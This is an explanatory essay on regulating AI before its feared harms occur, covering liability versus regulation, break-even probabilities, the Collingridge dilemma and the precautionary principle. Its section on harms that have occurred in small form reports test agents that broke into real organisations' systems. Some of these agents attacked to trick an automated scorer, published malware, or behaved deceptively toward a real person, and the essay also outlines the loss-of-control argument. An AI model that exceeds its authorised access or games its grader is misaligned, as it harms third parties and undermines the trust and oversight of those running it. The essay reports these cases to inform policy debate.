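# Whether AI should be regulated before its feared harms occur

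## What does it mean to regulate a harm that has not happened?

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide what to do about harms that have not happened yet. Suppose a company wants to release a new AI model that writes software and helps with research, but might also help someone carry out a biological attack or a crippling cyberattack. No attack that AI made possible has yet reached the scale people fear, and nobody can say how likely one is. The government could make the company test the model first, restrict the release, forbid it, or allow it and deal with any damage afterwards.

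Companies also have to decide whether to restrict AI before it causes harm. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for letting others download and adapt its models, published a policy on 3 December 2026 on which future models to release and how. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people and loss of human control over AI. DeepSeek may withhold a model from public download if it cannot demonstrate a margin of safety against grave risks. It has not named any model it will withhold.

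The policy requires separate approval for two ways of releasing a model. A *hosted model* stays on its developer's servers. People use it through a website or an API (a connection through which other programs call the model), and the developer can alter it, filter its answers or withdraw it. With an *open-weight model*, the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Anyone who has the weights can copy, change and run the model without the filters on the developer's website. DeepSeek therefore plans to switch off its service's protections when it tests models it may release for download. Much of the argument concerns *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, whether hosted or open-weight.

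An *unrealised harm* is one that people think a technology could cause but that has not yet happened at the feared scale. AI-enabled terrorism is an example. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that frontier developers and the British and American government institutes that assess AI risk now treat a major cyber, biological or chemical attack of this kind as a credible concern. By contrast, the Take It Down Act, a 2025 United States law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, addressed a harm that already had victims when the law was drafted.

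### Rules before the harm and rules after it

*Ex ante regulation*, such as testing duties, licences and bans, applies before any harm occurs. *Ex post regulation*, such as liability, penalties and recalls, applies afterwards. Ex post regulation can still prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to avoid causing it. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, point out that governments often use both at once. For example, an American drug maker must test a new medicine before the Food and Drug Administration licenses it, and patients injured by the medicine can still sue. The economists argue that when both are used, the ex ante standard should usually be laxer than it would be on its own, because the threat of a lawsuit already pushes firms to take care.

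Whether to rely more on liability or on regulation depends on the activity. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the danger, whether the party could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. In the hypothetical release, the developer probably knows its model better than any agency does, which favours liability. But a catastrophe could cost more than the developer owns, and victims might never trace an attack to a particular copy of a downloaded model. Both possibilities favour rules in advance.

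New technologies pose another problem for liability. Kolstad and his co-authors show that a firm may take too much or too little care when it cannot predict what standard a court will apply, and they give early genetic engineering as an example.

Ex ante regulation, which applies before harm occurs, is common. For example, aviation authorities certify aircraft before they carry passengers. But those authorities have decades of accidents to learn from, so they know what kills passengers and can estimate how often. A rule against a harm that has never happened is ex ante in a stronger sense, because the regulator has no earlier cases of that harm to learn from.

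### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The words for this lack of knowledge have technical meanings that everyday speech blurs. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, which drew on a century of environmental and health hazards, separates them as follows:

- *Risk*: the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and can put adequate probabilities on them.
- *Uncertainty*: the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes but has no adequate basis for their probabilities.
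- *Ignorance*: some of the possible outcomes are themselves unknown.

The agency's example of ignorance is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of chemicals that were relatively inert and less hazardous in ordinary use than the substances they replaced. Before scientists proposed a mechanism for ozone depletion in 1974, a regulator could not have assigned even a low probability to an ozone hole, because nobody had thought of the possibility.

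The release of a powerful model falls mostly under uncertainty, because people can describe the feared attack in some detail but lack the record needed to calculate its probability. Testing can supply some of the missing evidence. In August 2025 OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, published *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, for which its researchers retrained the company's open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity and compared the result with other models. Such a comparison gives evidence about how much help a determined misuser could get, but not about how many people would try or how often they would succeed. Some ignorance also remains, since a general-purpose model may have uses that neither its developer nor its testers have thought of.

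### When a rule is worth its cost

A government deciding under these conditions can make a rule against a harm that would not have occurred (a *false positive*) or fail to make a rule in time to prevent a harm that does occur (a *false negative*). The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) applies the same terms to past regulation and counts precautionary measures that later proved unnecessary as false positives.

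In a hypothetical example, a rule costs $10 billion, counting both compliance and the benefits that people lose or receive late. The harm it targets would cost $200 billion if it happened, and the rule would prevent half of it.

| | The harm would occur without a rule | The harm would not occur |
|---|---|---|
| **The government makes the rule** | The rule costs 10 and half the harm still happens: loss of 110 | False positive: loss of 10 |
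| **The government makes no rule** | False negative: loss of 200 | No loss |

Now write *C* for the cost of the rule, *H* for the size of the harm, *e* for the share of the harm that the rule prevents and *p* for the probability that the harm would occur without it. With no rule, the expected loss is *p* × *H*. With the rule, it is *C* + *p* × (1 − *e*) × *H*. The rule gives the smaller loss when

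*p* × *e* × *H* > *C*.

Dividing both sides by *e* × *H* gives the break-even probability, *C* / (*e* × *H*). With *C* = 10, *H* = 200 and *e* = 0.5, this is 10 / 100, or 10%. If the true probability is 5%, the government expects to lose 15 with the rule and 10 without it, so it should not adopt the rule. At 20%, it expects to lose 30 with the rule and 40 without it, so it should adopt the rule.

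This is a yes-or-no version of a standard calculation in the economics of accidents. Kolstad and his co-authors let the amount of precaution, *x*, vary continuously. Precaution costs *C*(*x*) and leaves an expected accident cost *A*(*x*), which is the probability of an accident times its damage, averaged over circumstances. The best *x* minimises *C*(*x*) + *A*(*x*), and there one more unit of precaution costs as much as the expected damage it prevents.

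The break-even probability is sensitive to its inputs. If the harm is ten times larger, the probability needed falls to 1%. If the harm stays the same but the rule prevents only 5% of it instead of half, the rule breaks even only when the harm is certain. A badly aimed rule can therefore fail the test even when the feared harm is very large. An argument for regulation needs an estimate of *e*, the share of the harm the rule would prevent, as well as the size of the harm.

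A false positive is also weaker evidence of bad judgement than it may seem. At the break-even probability, nine out of ten such rules would guard against something that was never going to happen, at a total cost of 90. The tenth would prevent 100 of harm at a cost of 10, and its net saving of 90 would offset the cost of the other nine. It is hard to tell afterwards which rule was the tenth. If a government restricts a model and no attack follows, the rule may have worked or the danger may never have existed.

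The simple calculation leaves out a good deal. It assumes that *p* is known, which it isn't under uncertainty. This matters less when the whole plausible range lies on one side of the break-even point. Two experts who put the chance at 20% and 60% should both support the rule, because both estimates are above that point. A range from 1% to 30% includes the break-even point, so it doesn't settle whether to regulate.

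It also assumes that the government decides once and learns nothing later. In practice, a year's delay might bring better evidence, and economists call the gain from keeping a choice open in the meantime *option value*. The harm *H* is a single number that does not separate repairable damage from *irreversible* damage, which nobody can undo, or can undo only at a cost or after a time that makes undoing it pointless. The cost *C* is supposed to stop when the government repeals the rule, but a firm that left the market because of a licensing requirement does not automatically come back when the requirement goes.

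### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why it may not be better to wait until more is known about a technology before regulating it. In a technology's early years, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, control "has become costly and slow".

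Collingridge's main illustration is the motor car. As Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, a government in 1908 could easily have altered the design and use of cars, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Those changes are hard to make now that the effects are plain. Collingridge called the process that makes them hard entrenchment: technologies come to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list features he associated with inflexible technologies, including long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and reliance on specialised infrastructure.

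Writers on AI often cite the dilemma, and some think AI makes it worse. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) links it to the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) adds that companies deploy AI continuously in critical infrastructure and other high-stakes settings, where people may recognise a bad effect only after it has done serious damage. Collingridge did not consider the dilemma insurmountable, as the same paper notes.

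*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two obvious ways to attack the problem: keep regulation flexible enough to follow the evidence, or try harder to predict the futures that a technology might bring. Collingridge had no faith in prediction and instead favored decisions that people can correct. He called a decision *corrigible* when those who made it can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does little damage and they can repair that damage at small expense. He thought that favoring such decisions was equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping future options open, and he accepted that this flexibility usually costs money.

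For the release described at the start, the remedy favours a hosted model over an open-weight one, because the developer can withdraw a hosted model if something goes wrong. The remedy also applies to the government's decision, since a rule that expires unless the legislature renews it is easier to correct than one that creates a permanent agency and an industry of compliance firms.

Croy objects that corrigibility does not remove the need to predict. Somebody has to decide how much flexibility is worth, and that depends on how bad the mistakes are likely to be. In 1908 nobody could have judged the worth of a system for monitoring air pollution that nobody foresaw. He concludes that developers should always keep some corrigible options among the alternatives they pursue, but he does not insist that every technology be corrigible. The objection seems sound about how much flexibility is worth,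 but it has less force for comparing two releases, since one can know that published weights are harder to recall than a hosted model without forecasting what anyone will do with either.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, argues from later experience that the tension between knowledge and control is real but rarely as disabling as the starkest version of the dilemma implies. If a new machine does harm in a familiar way, such as by emitting a known pollutant, regulators can act without understanding everything about the machine. The article finds that control is harder when the harm arises in a new way, when the danger depends on how people respond to the technology, or when the technology's capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined. General-purpose AI fits the last description fairly well, though a cyberattack carried out with its help may still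 exploit familiar weaknesses.

### The two positions

The precautionary position is that a government may act against a sufficiently grave harm before it has scientific certainty, because proof may not come until the harm has occurred. This position draws on the precautionary principle, which has weaker and stronger forms. In the strong form that *The Idea of Precaution* examines for biotechnology, people have a duty to prevent or limit possible damage even when they know only that its probability is greater than zero.

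Those who call such rules premature argue that a government cannot design a well-targeted rule for a harm it does not yet understand, while the costs of the rule begin at once. They would wait for more evidence and meanwhile rely on existing law and on liability for actual damage. The Trump administration has also raised concerns about the costs of regulation. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, the administration called in its 2025 AI Action Plan for removing "red tape and onerous regulation" on the ground that it holds back economic growth.

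## Which of the feared harms are still hypothetical?

Some of the feared harms of AI are already occurring, although people who call AI rules premature often describe the harms behind them as speculative. People already use AI to make sexual images of others without consent, whereas the fear that AI could end human life rests on reasoning about systems that no one has yet built. The table below sorts the main feared harms by the evidence that existed in early December 2026.

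| Evidence | Examples | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The harm has occurred | Sexual deepfakes; a teenager's suicide after heavy use of a chatbot | How much AI contributed to a particular case |
| The harm has occurred in small form | AI agents that entered real organisations' computer systems | Whether similar behaviour could do damage on a national scale |
| Tests have measured an ability that could lead to the harm | Help with biological weapons; hacking ability at a developer's own danger threshold | Whether anyone would use the ability, and whether they would succeed |
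| Only argument and trends support the fear | Loss of human control over AI; human extinction | Whether each step of the argument holds |

These grades describe the quality of the evidence, not the size or probability of the harms. A harm supported only by argument could still be more likely than one supported by a test.

### Harms that have occurred

In January 2026 Google and Character.ai, which makes a role-playing chatbot, agreed to settle a wrongful-death lawsuit brought by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had used the chatbot heavily before he died by suicide. No court ruled on the cause, so the chatbot's role in his death remains open to dispute. With sexual deepfakes the cause is less in doubt, because the AI-generated image is itself the injury.

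Homeland Security Newswire groups AI harms by the interest they injure: privacy, autonomy, equality or safety. This can help a legislature decide whom a law should protect, but it puts Garcia's loss and a biological attack that has never happened both under safety. Regulating a harm that has already occurred requires a different argument from regulating a hypothetical one. A legislator can vote for a law against deepfakes without relying on the precautionary principle, and still think that rules against AI-assisted pandemics are premature.

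### Harms that have occurred in small form

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. An *agent* is an AI model that uses software to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off protections that it applies to its public models.

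According to OpenAI (2026), the agents left their isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face to find solutions to the test. But METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI asked to investigate, found that the agents could already produce answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). About 700 agents took part.

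The breach caused limited but actual harm. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, but it was still checking whether customers' or partners' data had been affected. It rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the credentials and reported the breach to the police. OpenAI later found that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in a monitor that separates incidents from hazards, describes the breach as a direct harm to property and organisational assets.

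The main part of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were the intruders until 20 July. It had missed several warning signs in the preceding weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

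This sequence is relevant to the argument for relying on liability. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and still could not tell which model had attacked it, or whether that model was hosted or open-weight. It found out because the developer came forward. A criminal who had downloaded a model would have had no reason to come forward.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to review its own hacking tests. Anthropic found that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* gives the details:

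- Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data, and continued after identifying the system as real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded in the hour it was available.
- An internal research model stopped once it had concluded that its target was genuine.

The earliest of these cases dated from April. Anthropic suspended its hacking tests on 23 July and sent notices to the organisations on 27 July. Two had not detected anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Some of this activity therefore went unrecognised for about three months.

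Between 25 and 28 July, AI agents being tested by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against real people and organisations on the internet. This happened in 10 of 122 runs of AISI's hacking challenges, and the institute counted 19 such actions. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Its technical paper, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), reports that the attempts failed and that, to the best of the institute's knowledge, they did no real-world harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* explains that the agents had not escaped, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access. AISI had also disabled the developers' safety filters. The model Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, including what the institute called its clearest example of sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without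 specific instructions to do so.

All these agents were working on hacking tasks with some or all of their usual protections removed. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its three cases. This is a developer's claim about its own product, but it is plausible, and it limits what the incidents can show about ordinary use. AISI's rate of 10 runs in 122, or about 8%, applies only to the conditions of that test, so it can't be used to estimate how often people who use AI at work would see the same behaviour.

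Because the reports came out in one summer, the problem may also seem to have appeared more suddenly than it did. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had just disclosed an incident, and it found cases from the spring. OpenAI's investigation traced the activity that preceded its breach back to May. The incidents appear to be distinct. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports OpenAI's later statement that the AISI case and another involving the testing company Irregular were separate from its own.

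### An attack on a government ministry

On 26 November 2026 an attack hit the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits. Unlike the summer's incidents, it was deliberate and came from outside the AI laboratories. If AI made the attack possible, that would be strong evidence that the danger had spread beyond the laboratories.

The British government has not publicly established AI's role in the cyberattack. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, reports that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, first told a parliamentary committee that the attack's speed and nature indicated the use of AI tools. Later in the same answer, he said that the government was confirming it. His office said more cautiously that the attack's speed and nature "suggested" AI. Nobody has explained whether AI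 agents carried out the attack or only assisted human hackers. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* warns readers not to mistake the government's assessment for a completed forensic finding.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) took online services down as a precaution after the cyber attack, but pension and benefit payments continued. DWP has reported no evidence that it lost customers' data, though its investigation continues. LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack* reports that the platform for Universal Credit, which 8.4 million people were receiving in August, returned on 2 December. New claimants still could not verify their identity online.

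Confirming that AI was used to cause harm does not show how much difference it made. A technology's *marginal risk* is the risk it adds to what people could already do without it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's adviser on computer security, has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It found that the attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper, but that they used familiar weaknesses and the tools gave attackers no ability that ordinary criminals lacked. The marginal risk could still be large, because cheaper attacks let more people try, and try more often. Because the weaknesses are familiar, ordinary security repairs would prevent some of the harm. Some critics conclude that existing law is enough, since breaking into computers is already a crime.

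### Abilities that tests have measured

For biological weapons, the best evidence comes from tests. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues examined whether AI helps people without laboratory experience do practical biology. The 153 participants attempted tasks chosen to resemble parts of a dangerous project, and only some participants could use AI models. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

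If the two groups were about the same size, those percentages mean that four people finished with AI and five without it. That result cannot show that AI made people worse, and it is only slightly better evidence that AI made no difference. Even if AI had doubled the number who finished, from five to ten, a trial this small could easily have failed to distinguish the improvement from chance.

The researchers therefore also estimated the effect on a typical single task. Their central estimate was that AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with AI reducing the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubling it. The trial does not prove that AI gives novices no biological help, and quoting the 1.4 without the interval also overstates what it found.

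The participants used models from the middle of 2025. Later models are considerably more capable, and the evidence about them includes the developers' own tests. Several developers set thresholds of ability at which a model would need stronger protection, then test new models against them. In June 2026 Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reported that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could give significant help to attackers who already had ample resources. The company nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed GPT-6 Astra at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, the first time it had given a model that rating.

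Anthropic's finding doesn't contradict the trial. Hong and colleagues measured what novices achieved at a laboratory bench, while Anthropic was assessing a newer model's value to capable groups. A trained team may gain from advice that a beginner cannot put into practice. The models tested in a randomised trial are out of date by the time the results appear, whereas a threshold finding is recent but comes from the company that wants to sell the model. That conflict of interest makes a finding of safety less credible than a finding of danger, which usually brings restrictions on sales, although a company may also benefit from a reputation for building powerful models.

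Like OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, neither kind of evidence shows how many people would attempt an attack.

### Fears that rest on argument and trends

The argument that people could lose control of AI has several steps. Developers build systems that can plan and act better than people at most kinds of work. People give those systems more authority because it is profitable or because their competitors do. At least one system then pursues a goal its developers did not intend, and it can stop anyone from correcting it or switching it off. In the worst case, humanity does not survive. Trends in what AI can do lend some support to the early steps, but the later ones concern situations nobody has observed.

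There is still little to measure, as Anthropic's decision to postpone its next model illustrates. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, from November to January. Chief executive Dario Amodei wanted the time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend) and to protect its weights from theft. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The model does not exist yet, so nobody can test it, and the delay is evidence of what Anthropic's leaders expect rather than of any harm.

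Some measurable evidence makes the theft of a powerful AI model more plausible. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number Amodei considered representative of what AI tools were finding across the industry. This evidence has no direct bearing on what a stolen model would do.

Some of these fears can be checked because they come with a date. A recent Anthropic report suggested that small AI models might be only months away from behaving like computer worms, programs that copy themselves from one device to the next. The National Cyber Security Centre considers it highly likely that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on critical UK infrastructure by 2028. If those dates pass without such events, people should have less confidence in the reasoning behind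 the forecasts. The risk of extinction can't be checked this way, and estimates of its probability differ enormously.

### From a contained incident to a catastrophe

The Straits Times' *AI worms, ‘major’ incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit* reports that Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called the summer's incidents "early warning shots" at an industry summit in Dublin on 14 October 2026. He said the incidents were not that major because the systems "aren't that powerful yet", but that incidents could become major in the next couple of years unless companies and governments do more to secure the systems.

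Whether this follows depends on why the damage was small. If the agents did little harm because they lacked the ability to do more, more capable agents will not have that limit. But the agents at OpenAI also had the narrow purpose of passing a test, and destroying Hugging Face's data would not have helped them do that. A more capable agent with the same purpose might have done no more damage, or might have got its information without anyone noticing. Hassabis's explanation is probably partly right, but the incidents alone cannot establish how much it accounts for.

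Even an agent with a narrow purpose could unintentionally interrupt something patients depend on if the system in its way belonged to a hospital. The incidents are therefore evidence that serious accidental damage through computer networks is more likely, as are further intrusions and developers failing to notice them. They have almost no bearing on whether a terrorist could make a pathogen, which depends on laboratory work of the kind that Hong and colleagues studied.

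It is harder to judge how the incidents affect the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI agents. To illustrate what they can change, suppose that such a catastrophe requires three things: agents act without authorisation, nobody stops them in time, and they can do damage from which society cannot recover. Before 2026, someone might have put the probabilities of these at 50%, 20% and 1% (invented figures), each assuming the previous steps. Multiplying them gives a 0.1% probability of catastrophe.

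The first step has now happened, so its probability rises to 100%. Someone worried that OpenAI went a week without knowing what had happened might raise the probability of the second step from 20% to 40%. The total would then be 0.4%, four times the earlier estimate and enough to justify a rule whose break-even probability is 0.2%. Someone reassured by how quickly Hugging Face and AISI contained their incidents might instead lower the second probability to 10%, which would leave the total at 0.1%. Two reasonable people can therefore read the same reports and disagree about whether the danger has grown.

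Neither of them has learned much about the third figure, because no event of 2026 came close enough to an unrecoverable outcome for anyone to measure it. If it were 10% instead of 1%, both totals would be ten times larger.

Hassabis's conclusion also depends on how well people respond. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that after the summer's incidents Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and required each reassigned team to meet security criteria before it returned to its old job. OpenAI has increased its monitoring of agents. A warning that leads to effective repairs can leave the world safer than before, even though it revealed a danger people had underestimated. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether these repairs will keep pace with the models.

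Some harms may occur without a smaller incident first to serve as a warning. An AI agent that can enter one company's network will probably do so before another agent can disable a country's, and governments have already seen a contained incident involving AI agents. A biological attack might have no small version, because a group that fails in the laboratory may never be noticed and a group that succeeds could start an epidemic at its first attempt. A government that waits for a contained incident before it makes rules may therefore never get one for biological weapons.

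## What does the precautionary principle require, and is it coherent?

The precautionary principle is the usual justification for regulating against a harm that has not yet happened, such as an AI-assisted biological attack. Under this principle, a government need not wait for scientific certainty before it acts. The principle emerged in West German environmental policy in the 1970s. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, Kaivanto (2025) puts the number of definitions at more than twenty. Some allow a government to act, others require it to, and the most demanding would stop almost any new technology.

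### Three wordings

A version of the precautionary principle must specify how bad the feared harm has to be, how much evidence of it is needed, and what response should follow. Three influential documents differ on all three points.

| | Harm | Evidence | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rio Declaration, Principle 15 (1992)** | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Less than full scientific certainty | Governments may not use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
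| **Wingspread Statement (1998)** | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Some links between cause and effect may lack full scientific proof | Precautionary measures should follow, and whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof |
| **European Commission's Communication (2000)** | Dangerous effects on health or the environment that exceed the level of protection the European Union has chosen | A scientific evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern but cannot settle the risk | Authorities may take proportionate measures, and should review them as evidence arrives |

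The Rio Declaration came from a United Nations conference, and the Wingspread Statement came from 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists who met in Wisconsin. Of the two, only the Rio wording mentions costs. The European Commission asked for an examination of costs and benefits, but it also wrote that proportionality "cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis". *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites this line in its argument about AI.

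Suppose a company wants to release an AI model that might help someone carry out a biological attack. If a government extended the Rio wording to AI, it could not reject a testing requirement merely because no such attack has happened, but it could reject one that cost too much. Under the Wingspread wording, the company would have to show that the release was safe. Under the Commission's wording, officials would evaluate the evidence, choose a measure in proportion to it, and revisit that measure as tests improved.

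### Weak, strong and burden-shifting versions

Philosophers and lawyers often sort the wordings by strength. Under the *weak version*, uncertainty does not justify inaction. Under the *strong version*, a serious and scientifically plausible threat requires action. Another version shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to go ahead, who must show that the activity is safe enough. Principle 15 is the standard example of the weak version, while the Wingspread Statement combines the strong version with a shifted burden.

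If the burden of proof shifts to developers, how much they must show depends on the standard of proof. Kaivanto quotes a wording from 2002 under which an activity may not go ahead until scientific evidence shows that the damage "will not occur". Read literally, this requires complete certainty, which is more than a criminal court needs to convict. No developer could meet that standard, because no test can show that nobody will ever misuse a general-purpose model. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* says it is a misconception that the principle demands absolute proof. It says an activity's proponents must show safety up to some threshold, whereas under ordinary rules its opponents must show danger up to some threshold.

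A threshold of this kind gives a company a reason to find out what its model can do. If the law treats a product as safe until somebody proves otherwise, its maker may prefer not to test it. Christopher Weeramantry, a judge at the International Court of Justice, made the related point in a 1995 dissent on French nuclear tests that the party creating a danger may hold most of the information about it. A workable standard for AI might require a company to retrain its model for biology, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and show that the result helps an attacker little more than existing tools do. Taleb (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, also puts the burden on proponents, but only where the harm could spread through a whole system and end in irreversible ruin.

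### Sunstein's objection

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version contradicts itself. He took it to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. But regulation creates possible risks too. Suppose a government bans the hypothetical model because terrorists might use it. Hospitals might have used the same model to find weaknesses in their computer systems, and chemists to search for drugs, so the ban could also lead to deaths. The principle therefore forbids the ban, the release and any compromise that carries some risk, which leaves the government with no permitted option.

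Defenders of the principle can retreat to the weak version, which avoids contradiction because it does not require anyone to act. Sunstein considers that version true but trivial, since no reasonable person demands absolute proof before taking precautions. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, uses the term "dilemma objection" for the charge that the principle is either empty or incoherent.

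It is hard to call the weak version of the principle empty in the debate about AI, because some opponents of regulation do argue from uncertainty. The trade group Chamber of Progress objected that a California bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would force developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats". Druzin and colleagues also cite the legal scholar John McGinnis, who would postpone rules against existential risk until regulators know more. The weak version rules out such objections where they rest on uncertainty alone, but it doesn't rebut McGinnis's other argument, that regulation would get in the way of large and fairly certain benefits. Judging that argument still requires comparing a rule's drawbacks with the harm it might prevent.

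Defenders of the strong version have tried several repairs that Steel finds inadequate. One is to apply the principle only when the evidence of harm passes a fixed threshold, but the contradiction returns whenever the evidence that a precaution would itself cause harm passes the same threshold. It may also be impossible to tell whether a danger passes the threshold. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) raises this problem for precautions meant to protect AI systems that might be sentient, and the problem applies equally to estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe.

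Another way to repair the principle is to consider only the danger that prompted the decision. Under this rule, a doctor deciding whether to prescribe antibiotics before surgery would consider the infection they may prevent and ignore the resistant bacteria they may encourage. Steel sees no justification for ignoring a plausible and significant harm. Some defenders appeal instead to the idea that causing harm is worse than failing to do good. But banning a model is itself an action, so this idea counts against the ban if the ban causes deaths.

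A better reply, from the economist Alan Randall, is that most versions of the principle apply only to severe threats, and that the dangers of regulating and of not regulating are seldom equal. Andy Stirling (2016), who studies technology policy, similarly complains that critics often give little attention to the form precaution takes in a particular setting. A duty to test a model for two months plainly carries less danger than an epidemic, so precaution does not always paralyse decision-makers. Randall's reply helps less with a long ban on AI that could have sped up medical progress, because many lives may be at stake on both sides.

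Sunstein himself accepts a narrower "Anti-Catastrophe Principle". It allows a large margin of safety against potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability, provided regulators choose the least costly means.

### Gardiner's restricted version

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a similar restriction in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He started from *maximin*, the principle of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin needs no probabilities, so it suits uncertainty, but it can be absurdly cautious. The rule in the earlier example costs $10 billion and would prevent half of a $200 billion harm. At worst, the country loses $110 billion with the rule and $200 billion without it, so maximin favours the rule. If the rule cost $95 billion, the worst-case loss with it would be $195 billion. Maximin would still favour the rule because that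 loss is $5 billion smaller, even though the country would spend $95 billion for nothing if the harm was never going to occur.

Some writers prefer *minimax regret*, which compares each option with the best one available in the same circumstances and chooses the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall. If the harm occurs, a government without the $95 billion rule loses $5 billion more than it needed to. If the harm does not occur, a government with the rule loses $95 billion more than it needed to. A government using minimax regret would therefore reject the rule. The two methods can conflict, and both have supporters who call them precautionary.

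Gardiner keeps maximin but confines it to cases that meet four conditions, which draw on the political philosopher John Rawls:

- Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have unacceptable possible outcomes.
- The feared outcomes are realistic.

The $95 billion rule fails the second condition unless the country hardly cares about losing 95.

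An AI-assisted epidemic meets the first and third conditions, and probably the fourth, because tests have measured some of the abilities involved. Loss of human control over AI is less likely to meet the fourth, because the case for it rests largely on argument. Gardiner would interpret a disagreement about this as one over whether the conditions hold, as he does with the controversy over climate precautions.

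The second condition is the hardest to meet, because AI may bring large medical and economic benefits. Whether a rule meets it depends on how much of those benefits people would give up. A two-month testing requirement delays the benefits of one model while people go on using earlier ones, whereas a permanent ban on anything more capable than today's models might prevent most of the benefits still to come. Even so, if the new model would save 1,000 lives a month (an invented figure), two months of testing would lead to 2,000 deaths that the model would have prevented. A patient with an untreatable disease also has good reason to care about gains above the minimum, because the minimum is not acceptable for her.

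The economist Jonathan Aldred reads the condition differently, as holding when an outcome is so bad that no gain could outweigh it. Human extinction plausibly qualifies, since it would also kill the people the new medicine was meant to save. A cyberattack that cost billions probably doesn't, because better medicine could easily be worth more. If Aldred is right, large benefits can disqualify a rule against lesser harms, but not a rule against extinction.

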